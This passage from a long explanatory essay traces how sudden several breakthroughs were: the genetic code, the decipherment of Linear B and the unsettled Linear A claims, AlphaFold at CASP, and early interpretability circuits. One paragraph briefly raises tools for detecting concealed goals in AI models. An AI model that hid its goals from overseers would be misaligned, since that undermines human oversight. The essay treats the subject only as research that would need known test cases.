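The finished table has 61 codons for amino acids and three that end the chain. Genetic experiments had identified two of the stop codons, UAA and UAG, by 1965. The third, UGA, followed in 1967, so the usual date of 1966 for the complete code is slightly early.

### How sudden was it?

The five events that people call a breakthrough fall at different times here:

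| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Key step | 1961 | U-only RNA produced chains of phenylalanine |
| Filling-in | 1961–67 | Biologists assigned the other codons |
| Independent check | 1961 onwards | Mutations in viruses, bacteria and people fitted the assignments |
| Acceptance | 1961–68 | Experts accepted the method at once and the table as it filled up |
| Practical use | From 1978 | Bacteria made human insulin from artificial genes |

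Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment supplied only one of the table's 64 entries, or two with proline, plus a method that could supply more. That method could not reveal the order of bases in codons containing more than one kind of base, so finishing the table also required the binding test and Khorana's chains. The experiment still deserves to be called the key step, because it turned a puzzle that theorists had failed to solve for eight years into work that several laboratories could plan and divide, though that work was only partly routine.

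The pace depends on what one counts. Biologists identified the bases of about 50 entries in the first three years, without necessarily knowing their order, and needed two or three more years for the rest. Until 1964 they were certain of the order for only three entries (UUU, CCC and AAA), and they established it for nearly all the others in the next two years. Someone counting only entries with a certain order would have seen very little progress in 1963, just before the fastest part of the work.

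The checks were strong because they came from several unrelated kinds of evidence. The table predicts which amino acids can replace one another when a single base changes. In sickle-cell disease, for example, valine replaces glutamic acid in haemoglobin, which fits the table because changing the middle base of GAG, a codon for glutamic acid, gives GUG, a codon for valine. Crick and colleagues had predicted that a gene with one added and one missing base would produce a protein with a run of altered amino acids between the two points. George Streisinger's group found such a run in a virus protein in 1966.

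Scientists accepted the key step almost immediately. About 35 people heard Nirenberg describe the experiment at a congress in Moscow in 1961, and Crick then arranged for him to speak again to a much larger audience. In his Nobel lecture the next year, Crick called it the breakthrough in the coding problem, though he doubted most of the individual codon assignments. Nirenberg and Khorana shared a Nobel Prize in 1968. Practical use took longer because it also required ways to make genes and insert them into bacteria. Insulin made this way reached patients in 1982, 21 years after the first codon was identified.

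### What the table left unexplained

Khorana said in 1968 that biologists had solved the code "at least in the restricted one-dimensional sense". Given the bases of a gene, anyone with the codon table can write down the amino acids of its protein in order. Crick suspected that the table's arrangement might be a series of historical accidents, in which case no theory could have predicted it and the meaning of each codon had to be proved separately. Hayes's *Ode to the Code* describes continuing resistance to that view, partly because some microbes use slightly different codes, which suggests that natural selection could have improved the arrangement.

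The table also gives no information about when a cell uses a gene. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same person have almost the same DNA and use the same code, but they make different sets of proteins. François Jacob and Jacques Monod were studying this problem in bacteria while others worked on the code. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts their 1961 proposal that some genes specify proteins while others control how much protein a cell makes. Biologists have since explained many such controls in detail, but they still often cannot predict from DNA alone which genes a cell will use. Only 1 to 2% of human DNA codes for protein, so the table does not help explain most of the genome.

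Knowing a protein's amino acids also does not reveal what it does, because its function depends largely on the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Nirenberg noted in 1968 that the order of the amino acids determines this shape, but biologists took another half-century to predict the shape from the order. Many proteins still have no known function.

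## The decipherment of Linear B, and the case of Linear A

Biologists working on the genetic code could make new RNA to test an idea, but someone deciphering an ancient script has only the texts that survive. Both progress and checking therefore depend on how many texts there are. Two scripts from Bronze Age Crete illustrate this. Scholars have been able to read Linear B since 1952, but they still cannot understand Linear A, although it uses many of the same signs.

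The British archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos, in Crete, in March 1900 and found clay tablets within a week. Most were in Linear B, which palace clerks used from about 1400 to 1190 BC. Evans soon saw that they were accounts, but he was slow to publish them. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) reports that only 120 of more than 3,000 tablets and fragments were available by 1935.

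Evans also believed that the people of Knossos were not Greek, and most archaeologists followed him. In 1939 Carl Blegen found about 600 more Linear B tablets at Pylos, on the Greek mainland. This might have suggested that the language was Greek, but Evans's followers proposed that raiders had brought the tablets from Crete as loot, or had carried off Cretan scribes and put them to work. The Second World War delayed publication of the Pylos tablets until 1951, and the main volume on the Knossos tablets followed in 1952. Chadwick thinks that faster publication would have brought some progress but probably not a decipherment.

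### Structure before sound

Scholars could learn a lot from the tablets without reading them. Linear B has 87 signs that occur in groups separated by small vertical strokes. This is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable such as *pa* or *ti*. Other signs stood alone in front of numerals, and many were recognisable pictures of men, horses or chariots. A tablet with a column of sign groups, each followed by the picture for a man and the number one, was clearly a list of men's names.

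Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, went furthest with this approach in the 1940s. She showed that the word introducing the total at the end of a list had one form for men and male animals and another for women and female animals, so the language distinguished genders. She also found sets of three related words that began alike but ended differently, which suggested that the endings changed to express grammar. Palaima (2020) quotes a 1954 talk in which Ventris, who deciphered the script, credited Kober with the first systematic analysis of Linear B, which deliberately did not assign sounds to the signs.

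An example from the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* shows why such endings are useful. The Italian word for "good" is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine, or bu-o-no and bu-o-na in syllables. Someone who can't read the signs can still see that the two words differ only in the last one, and can guess that the two last signs share a consonant. Adding a second word extends the method. *Vero* and *vera* ("true") give ve-ro and ve-ra. If the change of ending does the same grammatical job in both words, *no* and *ro* probably share a vowel, and so do *na* and *ra*. The four signs then form a small grid:

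| | One vowel | Another vowel |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant | no | na |
| Another consonant | ro | ra |

The person drawing this grid would not know any of the sounds, only which signs belong in the same row or column.

Deciphering a script depends on agreeing which marks are the same sign. Scribes wrote the same sign in different ways, just as people do with letters today, and anyone who counts the variants separately will get misleading statistics. Emmett Bennett, who edited the Pylos tablets, worked out the standard list of signs by comparing examples. The 1952 volume on Knossos, which relied on Evans's old drawings, still confused some signs and counted variants of others as separate signs.

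Michael Ventris, a British architect, had been interested in the script since he heard Evans lecture when he was 14. He combined Kober's and Bennett's work in a series of larger grids and sent them to other scholars with numbered notes on his progress. A grid can save a lot of guessing. Suppose a script has 60 signs, one for each combination of 12 consonants and 5 vowels. Identifying one sign gives the consonant of its whole row and the vowel of its whole column. Twelve well-chosen signs, one from each row and between them covering every column, would give the sounds of the other 48. A wrong guess affects just as many signs, but it produces nonsense in many words at once, so it should be easier to notice.

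### Amnisos and Knossos

In early 1952 Ventris guessed the sounds of two signs. He took one to be *a* because it was very common at the beginning of words. We'd expect this of a plain vowel sign, since a vowel later in a word usually follows a consonant and shares its sign. He took the other to be *ni* because it resembled the sign for *ni* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. He also suspected that certain words in the headings of the Knossos tablets were the names of Cretan towns. Lyons (2024), in *The decipherment of Linear B*, calls Ventris's use of Kober's patterns to look for place names his great intuitive leap.

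Amnisos was the harbour of Knossos. A script of simple syllables would spell it a-mi-ni-so, leaving out the final *s*. Ventris looked for a word of four signs with his *a* in first place and his *ni* in third, and he found one. In the modern numbering of the signs it is 08-73-30-12. Another likely place name, 70-52-12, had the same last sign:

| Step | 08-73-30-12 | 70-52-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that 08 is *a* and 30 is *ni* | a-?-ni-? | ?-?-? |
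| Try Amnisos | a-mi-ni-so | ?-?-so |
| Use the grid | a-mi-ni-so | ?o-no-so |
| Try Knossos | a-mi-ni-so | ko-no-so |

In the grid, signs 70 and 52 were in the same column as 12, so if 12 was *so*, they both had to end in *o*. Sign 52 was also in the same row as 30, so it had to begin with *n*. Only the consonant of sign 70 was still missing, and *k* gave the name of the town where Evans had found the tablets.

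The two names gave Ventris the sounds of six signs. With a complete grid, he could also have deduced *ki*, *mo* and *si*, because the six signs contain the consonants *k*, *m*, *n* and *s* and the vowels *i* and *o*. Each new sound made other words partly readable, and more and more of them looked Greek.

Ventris had not expected this. In 1940, aged 18, he published an article arguing that the language was related to Etruscan, from ancient Italy, and wrote that the Greek theory required "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". He still favoured Etruscan in early 1952. On 1 June that year he wrote a note entitled "Are the Knossos and Pylos Tablets Written in Greek?", which he called "a frivolous digression", according to *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (Nash, 2024). A month later he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were written in Greek.

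His change of mind is some evidence that he was right, because he had argued against the result he got. The theorists who devised genetic codes with room for 20 amino acids, by contrast, all knew which number they wanted. The two place names alone were fairly weak evidence, since Ventris had many Cretan names to choose from and many words to try them on. But the same sounds also produced the Greek words for shepherd, potter, bronzesmith and goldsmith in lists of people and their trades. The two forms of the word for "total" that Kober had told apart by their use came out as *to-so* and *to-sa*, which match masculine and feminine forms of a Greek word for "so much".

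### The tripod tablet

John Chadwick, a classicist at Cambridge who had broken codes during the war, heard the broadcast and asked to see Ventris's working. He was convinced within days, and the two began to work together.

Other scholars had reason to hesitate, because the spelling rules that Ventris needed were loose. Linear B leaves out many consonants, including *s* at the end of a word, and uses the same signs for *l* and *r*. The spelling *pa-te* can stand for *pater* ("father") or *pantes* ("all"). A sceptic could reasonably suspect that these rules would let anyone read almost any list as Greek.

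The best answer came from a tablet that Ventris had not used. Ventris mentions sending Blegen an experimental word list and table of sounds in *Letter from Michael Ventris to Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., July 9, 1952* (Ventris, 1952). Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos that summer, and in 1953 he tried the table on one of them. Its first word came out as *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods". Beside it were a picture of a three-legged vessel and the number 2. The tablet also has pictures of jars with four handles, three handles and none, and the words next to each jar turned out to describe it in Greek.

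This was a strong test because the pictures show what the words mean, whatever the signs sound like. As a rough estimate, if each of the four signs in the first match could equally well have had any of 60 sounds, there were 60<sup>4</sup>, or about 13 million, possible readings. Even if a hundred of them would have passed as a Greek word for tripods, a wrong table would have produced one by chance only about once in 130,000 tries.

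The history of Greek provided another check. The later dialects of Arcadia, in southern Greece, and distant Cyprus were so similar that scholars already thought both descended from the Greek of the Bronze Age palaces. Chadwick points out that a reading that seriously conflicted with the Arcadian dialect would have had little chance of being right.

Ventris and Chadwick set out their evidence in a 1953 article and a large 1956 edition of the tablets, *Documents in Mycenaean Greek*. Ventris died in a car crash at 34, shortly before the book came out. A few classicists were still attacking the decipherment then, mainly over the spelling rules, but they didn't have a better explanation for the tripod tablet.

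### Dating the breakthrough

The key step was the reading of the place names in the first half of 1952, and the strongest independent check followed in 1953. Experts began to accept the decipherment within days, and most had accepted it by the late 1950s. It became useful for learning history as soon as Ventris could read the first lists. The work of assigning sounds to the signs is still unfinished. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, estimates that Ventris had sounds for about two-thirds of the signs when he gave his broadcast, and that nearly one-sixth remained uncertain or unknown almost seventy years later. Of the 87 signs, he therefore had about 58 by July 1952, and scholars have added only about 15 since. Many of the missing signs are rare, so they hinder reading less often than the fraction suggests.

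The key step therefore produced a much larger share of the final result than in the case of the genetic code, where the first experiments identified only one or two of the 64 codons. A graph of Linear B signs with known sounds would stay near zero for half a century and then rise to two-thirds in about five months. But it would leave out what Kober, Bennett and Ventris had already learned about how the signs were related, without which a few guessed sounds could not have revealed so many others. A count of the signs placed in the grid would have shown progress before 1952, but nobody could have used it to predict the date of the decipherment, because nobody knew that the language was a familiar one.

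If the language had been lost, Ventris might have worked out how to pronounce the tablets but not what they meant. Scholars are roughly in this position with Linear A.

### Why Linear A did not follow

Cretans used Linear A from about 1750 to 1450 BC, and Linear B developed from it. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) reports that Linear A has 97 different signs, 64 of which recur in Linear B with slight changes. If the shared signs kept their sounds, scholars can pronounce much of the surviving Linear A text. Chadwick warned that some signs may have changed sounds, just as the letter X stands for *kh* in Greek and *x* in the Roman alphabet.

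Pronouncing the words has revealed very little about their meaning. Lists in Linear A often end with a word that scholars read as *ku-ro*, followed by the sum of the numbers above it, so the word must mean something like "total". It is nothing like the Linear B word for "total", which is one reason to think the languages are different. Scholars have linked the language of Linear A to Hittite, Sanskrit, Greek, Basque and the Semitic family, which includes Hebrew and Arabic, but have not agreed on any of these. Nobody has found a Linear A text with a translation.

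The Linear A corpus is also very small. Braović and colleagues count about 7,400 signs in 1,370 documents, an average of five or six signs per document. Words average 3.3 signs, so the corpus contains at most about 2,200 words, many of them in inventories.

Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a 1974 book on archaeological decipherment, argues that one can calculate how much text a provable decipherment needs. In a comment quoted in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that we have too little Linear A text if its language is unrelated to any we know, and barely enough if it is related to one. With too little text, a proposed decipherment can be neither proved nor disproved. She says Semitic languages are among the harder cases because their consonants and vowels carry different parts of a word's meaning, while each Linear A sign combines a consonant and a vowel.

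### The claim of 2026

*AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, June 2026) reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, believed he had deciphered the script. The blog's author knows him socially. Di Mino thinks the language is an extinct Semitic one that predates biblical Hebrew. The scholar Cyrus Gordon argued in 1957 that Linear A was Semitic, but he persuaded few others.

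Di Mino started from a prayer found in different versions at several Cretan sanctuaries. Its first word includes sign 301, which has no accepted sound. He read it as *na*, which let him connect the word to a Semitic root, n-w-y, "to dwell". From there he proposed sounds for 40 signs, 13 of them previously unknown, and English translations for 408 words.

Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to write software that searched the texts and tested his ideas against them. Adkins (2026) stresses in *Cracking the code* that the central idea came from Di Mino, not the AI. A corrected version of the same article on Stuff adds that Di Mino himself made the comparison with ancient Semitic inscriptions.

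Like Ventris, Di Mino guessed one word and used it to read others. But Ventris had built his grid from patterns in the tablets before he assigned any sounds, so it could have shown that his readings of Amnisos and Knossos were inconsistent with each other. AI Clambake's account of Di Mino's work describes no comparable constraint. Di Mino's reading of sign 301 also requires two signs for the same sound, or for two very similar sounds, because the same prayer contains another sign that scholars already read as *na*. This is possible, since Linear B has a few such pairs, but it needs an explanation.

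Semitic roots are also easy to find by accident. Most consist of three consonants. If the script distinguishes about 12 consonants, there are only 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible sequences, and Arabic alone has several thousand roots. A random three-syllable word therefore has a good chance of resembling a root in some Semitic language, often with several meanings to choose from. Di Mino's 13 new sounds and 408 translations make 421 conclusions from about 7,400 signs, or one for every 18 signs. Software that tests ideas quickly will help reject bad ones, but it also makes it easier to find one that fits such a small body of text by chance.

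Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June, according to AI Clambake. Adkins, a doctoral student in computing, still described the claim as under review in August, and no specialist in the region's scripts appears to have published a verdict by early December. Other research still treats the question as open. Altuntaş (2026), writing for the news site Arkeonews, calls the Minoan language lost in an article about a new study by Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne, which compares Linear A with the Phaistos Disk, another undeciphered Cretan text. The lack of a verdict is weak evidence either way, because if Barber is right, specialists may be unable to refute the claim even if it is wrong.

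The Indus script has the same problem as Linear A. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that researchers are arguing about a preprint that claims to have decoded the language of the ancient Indus civilisation in South Asia.

### How to check a reading of Linear A

A text in both Linear A and a known language would be the best check, but something like the tripod tablet might be enough. Di Mino would have to publish his full word list and the sounds he assigns to the signs. Somebody else would then apply them to a text he hadn't used, preferably one with pictures or numbers that show its subject. *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* (languagehat, 2025) describes a new text on an ivory object from Knossos, with about 119 signs, more than any other known inscription in the script. Its main text has no numerals, so a wrong translation would be harder to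 catch than in an inventory. Still, it could serve as a test if Di Mino didn't use it to develop his reading, because a correct word list should turn it into grammatical sentences that suit a religious object.

He could also test his method without any new discoveries. Miguel Valério and Michele Corazza faced the same difficulty when they trained a neural network to sort the signs of Cypro-Minoan, an undeciphered script from Cyprus. They tried the network on a related script that scholars can read, and Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* reports that it was right 70% of the time. Di Mino could similarly take 7,400 signs of Linear B, pretend not to know that the language is Greek, and search them for Semitic words as he did with Linear A. If he found another few hundred plausible translations, the 408 from Linear A would be very weak evidence, but if he found only a handful, his claim would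 become much more credible.

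## Protein folding

The codon table does not reveal a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biologists use the phrase "protein folding problem" for two questions about that shape. The first is what shape a given sequence will end up in. The second is how the chain gets there, meaning which parts come together first and which forces drive them. Neural networks now predict the final shape well for most single proteins, but the second question is still largely open. The two are easy to confuse because, as *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022) points out, people often say "protein folding" when they mean predicting the final shape.

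### Why the shape should be predictable

Around 1961 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA, until it stopped working. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme folded up again and worked. Nothing in the test tube except the enzyme's own amino-acid sequence could have determined its shape, so in principle someone who knew only the sequence could work out the shape.

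Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, showed later in the 1960s why this would be hard. If a chain has 100 amino acids and each can take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. Trying all of them at ten trillion per second would take over 10<sup>27</sup> years, and the universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old. *AI revolutions in biology* notes that the argument holds even for a small part of a protein. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so folding can't be a random search. Something must guide it, but Levinthal's argument doesn't show what, or whether a computer could find the final shape by a shortcut unrelated to the route the protein takes.

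### A blind test every two years

Designers can easily build a method that does well on structures they have already seen. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, guards against this. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters are about to determine, or have determined but not yet published, and release only the sequences. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and fully automatic systems have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

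The main score runs from 0 to 100. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids, each located by one particular carbon atom, that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 30% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 75% within 4 and 95% within 8 would score 62.5. In predictions that score above 50, the chain usually follows the right overall path. A score of about 90 is normally the best one can expect, because the experimental structures contain errors too.

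The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable similarity to any known structure. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) reports that the best scores on these barely changed for roughly ten years before 2012. They rose slightly in 2014 and substantially in 2016. The AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) first entered the competition in 2018 with AlphaFold, which won, and returned in 2020 with AlphaFold 2.

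There are two ways of following the scores through these rounds. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the typical score of the best single team. CASP has published averages for the best predictions that any team submitted:

| Contest | Best team | Best predictions from any team |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | 52.9 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | Under 60 | 65.7 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 | About 85 |

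The last figure comes from CASP's trend line for difficult targets. It is slightly below AlphaFold 2's score because that score is a median, which a few very bad results barely affect.

### How many years of progress?

If we round the best team's 2018 score up to 60, it had been rising by 10 points a year. At that rate, the 27 points gained by 2020 would have taken 2.7 years instead of two, so the discontinuity is just 0.7 years. CASP's averages had been rising by 6.4 points a year and then rose by about 19.3 in two years. That is about three years of progress at the earlier rate, which gives a discontinuity of one year.

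This seems far too small for a result that astonished the contest's organizers. The estimate is small partly because the earlier rate already includes the first AlphaFold's gain. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the recent average, so the rate before DeepMind arrived was closer to 5.6 points a year. At that rate, the discontinuity in 2020 was nearly three years. A baseline that includes the flat decade gives a much larger discontinuity. For example, if the best team had already scored 40 in 2006, the average rate up to 2018 was only 1.7 points a year and the discontinuity was about 14 years. Only this last estimate would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

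Experimental error also caps the score, so a team starting from 60 could gain only about 30 points. At 10 points a year, even a perfect result in 2020 would have been a discontinuity of only one year.

Forecasts are another way to judge how sudden the advance was. AlQuraishi, who had entered the 2018 contest, wrote afterwards that average scores might reach about 85 in four years if the trend continued, but he saw no real reason to think it would without new ideas. Scores reached that level in two years, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) he wrote that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid". A two-year error is modest for a problem that had been open for half a century, and it suggests that someone who watched the scores closely had fair warning from about 2016. The change would have looked more abrupt to someone who only wanted to know whether a computer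 could replace an experiment. In 2020 about two-thirds of all targets, easy and hard, reached a score of 90, and AlphaFold 2 produced nearly all of the best predictions.

AlphaFold 2's lead was so large that the assessors grew suspicious. Entrants appear under code numbers until the contest ends, and one assessor, Nick Grishin, said that group 427 was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes how one target helped to settle the question. Andrei Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a microbe's membrane protein but had tried for about ten years to work out its structure without success. Nobody had the answer, so the group could not have stolen it, and AlphaFold 2's prediction gave the laboratory the starting point it needed.

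### What the jump rested on

AlphaFold learned from structures that other people had determined over several decades. Experimenters deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held over 225,000 structures by early 2025, according to *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction* (2025). Results for RNA give some idea of how much this data mattered. RNA molecules also fold, but the archive contains far fewer of their structures and gained only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. In that year's contest, neural networks still did no better on RNA than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think the shortage of data is the most likely reason, though RNA may also be harder to predict.

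The second ingredient was a way to compare a protein with its relatives in other species to find out which of its parts touch. Suppose that the 12th and 80th amino acids in a chain sit side by side in the folded protein, and attract each other because the 12th has a positive charge and the 80th a negative one. A mutation that makes the 12th negative will weaken the protein, but a second mutation that makes the 80th positive can repair it. Over millions of years, some species will acquire both changes. A researcher who lines up thousands of related sequences will then see that the two positions tend to change together, and can guess that they touch even though they are far apart along the chain. Knowing enough of these contacts leaves few possible shapes for the whole chain.

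Attempts to do this in the 1990s failed because the statistics were too simple to separate direct contacts from indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. Better methods arrived around 2011. According to CASP's figures, 27% of the best group's predicted contacts were correct in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Few people outside the field followed this part of the problem. Those who did would have been less surprised by the rise in structure scores up to 2018, but not by the rise after it, since contact predictions did not noticeably improve between 2018 and 2020.

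The third ingredient was the design of the networks. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that a deep network could improve the contact predictions by processing all pairs of positions together. Xu then had the network predict how far apart two amino acids were, not just whether they touched. In *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (Xu, 2018), this gave the correct fold for 21 of the 37 hardest proteins from the 2016 contest. Using predicted contacts gave 9, and the best team in the contest had got 11 right.

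The first AlphaFold used the same idea, which DeepMind seems to have reached independently, and extended it by predicting a probability for every range of distances between each pair of amino acids. DeepMind's researchers combined these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest where all the distances looked most plausible, then adjusted the shape of the chain step by step to lower the function's value. They had tried more complicated ways of assembling the protein, and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from such ideas and half from good engineering.

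*AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, HackerNoon's reprint of the developers' 2021 paper, describes AlphaFold 2 as "a completely different model". Like a language model, it uses attention, here to pass information between the related sequences and a table of all pairs of positions. The final part of the network outputs each atom's position directly. Because there is no separate folding step, the whole network can be trained at once on errors in the finished structure.

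Many experts had expected the final gains in accuracy to require physics. In 2008 CASP added a category for methods that refine a roughly correct structure, often by simulating the forces between atoms. The organisers believed that such methods would be essential for placing individual atoms correctly. After the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this was probably wrong, since no refined structure was nearly as accurate as those AlphaFold 2 had produced directly.

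### Was the problem solved?

The argument over the word "solved" began at the 2020 CASP conference. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the folding problem for single proteins. In their slides, *3D assessment* (2020), the assessors Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that it had taken 26 years to "solve" the problem, and the quotation marks are theirs.

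Later results support Moult on the final shape of single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants in 2024 found the overall fold of every target. Scores had hardly risen since 2022, probably because most predictions already matched the experimental structures to within experimental error. Large proteins were the main exception. Nobody scored 90 on 21 targets or parts of targets, and 18 of these came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, run by Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, now offers over 260 million predicted structures. By August 2026 Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), that this was "not surprising", because the company had chosen a problem on which it could clearly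 succeed or fail, and it had succeeded.

Proteins that work together or change shape are harder to predict. Accuracy on complexes of several proteins nearly doubled by one measure in 2022, after researchers adapted AlphaFold's methods to them, but there was little further progress in 2024. Predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets were still often wrong. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have stretches with no fixed shape, although Anfinsen had assumed that each sequence has one working shape. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one of these included an accurate prediction of a shape that was not already known. CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as suggesting a plateau, and its organisers built the 2026 contest around these weaker areas.

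Researchers have made less progress on the folding process. The 2022 work on structure predictors and physics examined the intermediate shapes that several programs generate on the way to their final answer. If the programs had learned how proteins fold, these shapes should have resembled the stages of real folding. They did not match the intermediates seen in experiments, and they predicted whether a protein folds in one step or several less accurately than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. *FoldPAthreader* (2024) used AlphaFold's database to look for pieces of structure that distantly related proteins share, on the hypothesis that these form first. Its predictions agreed partly with experiments, but the hypothesis came from the researchers and not from the network. A 2025 review, *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, still treated it as an open question how far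 biologists are from a deep understanding of protein structure.

The missing folding pathways matter in practice because Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases both involve misfolded proteins, and knowing a protein's correct shape doesn't show where its folding went wrong.

It is also hard to explain why AlphaFold predicts one shape and not another, even with access to every parameter. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold does not explicitly derive its answers from a compact theory of folding. If it has learned general rules that biologists could state and use, someone would have to extract them from the trained network. In *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, Ben-Tal (2026) writes that the last five years brought more progress than the previous fifty, and lists explainability among the advances likely in the next twenty years.

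### Predicting without explaining

The genetic code gave biologists both prediction and explanation, because the table that predicts a protein's sequence also shows which base to change to alter that sequence. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape more accurately than any theory of folding does, but it has added little to biologists' understanding of why the protein takes that shape or what steps it goes through as it folds.

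For many purposes, good enough predictions make an explanation unnecessary. Lupas's laboratory needed a shape, and how the network had arrived at it made no difference. AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and these estimates have proved reliable for single proteins in CASP's tests, so a user can often tell when to trust it. Having a theory also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in an RNA molecule, but methods based on physics predict its shape no better than neural networks do.

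An explanation becomes more valuable when data is scarce or when someone needs to know what else could happen. AlphaFold usually gives one likely shape. This is weak evidence that the protein has only one, because methods built on AlphaFold often miss alternative shapes. A correct and usable theory of folding could, in principle, show that no second shape was possible.

The same split could occur with neural networks. Researchers might build a tool that predicts a model's behaviour, or describes its activations in words, long before they can explain the underlying computations. AlphaFold improved quickly partly because its developers could train it on a huge archive of measured structures and test it on new, unpublished ones. A tool for detecting concealed goals would need a comparable supply of models whose goals researchers already knew.

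## The record of mechanistic interpretability since 2020

Interpretability has no equivalent of CASP, which scored protein structure predictions on one scale for decades. Researchers choose their own networks, behaviours and tests, so anyone tracking progress has to compare results that weren't designed for comparison. The networks range from one with ten parameters to commercial language models, and researchers have put some explanations through much harder tests than others.

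### Circuits found by hand

In 2020 Olah and colleagues published circuits they had found in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with roughly seven million parameters. Their best-tested explanation was of the curve detectors, which they could rebuild by setting weights by hand. Nobody extended this work to the whole network, and most researchers soon moved to language models. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that the earlier neuron-by-neuron survey had missed.

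The induction head was the first circuit in language models to become widely known. An attention layer has several heads, each of which copies information between tokens differently. An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mr Okafor", the head makes "Okafor" more likely when "Mr" appears again. First, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked "Mr". The induction head then finds a token marked "Mr" and copies it.

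Anthropic's researchers read this mechanism from the weights of very small models. In 2022 they found heads that behaved the same way in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the evidence in those models came mainly from how the heads responded to repeated random text. Induction heads are still a standard example of a mechanism that recurs across models, but describing them as doing induction leaves out most of what they contribute. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate among alignment researchers, the participants discussed replacing such a head with a short program that does only induction. They thought the program would recover about 10–20% of the model's performance, on a scale where 0% means replacing the head's output with its average and 100% means leaving the head alone.

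Also in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers fixed the output of every other head at its average for similar sentences, the model kept most of its preference for the right name.

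The circuit was also harder to test because when the researchers switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that had done little before took over part of the job. Seeing no effect after switching off a component therefore doesn't prove that the component was idle. Later researchers found that the circuit's score depended heavily on details such as whether they froze whole heads or single connections. The explanation is still accepted as a rough outline, and researchers still commonly test new methods on a simplified version of the sentences.

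### An algorithm in a very small network

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything that one network did, but it was tiny and its only task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If 113 steps make a full turn, then adding two numbers means adding two angles, and passing a full turn subtracts 113, which leaves the remainder.

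The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

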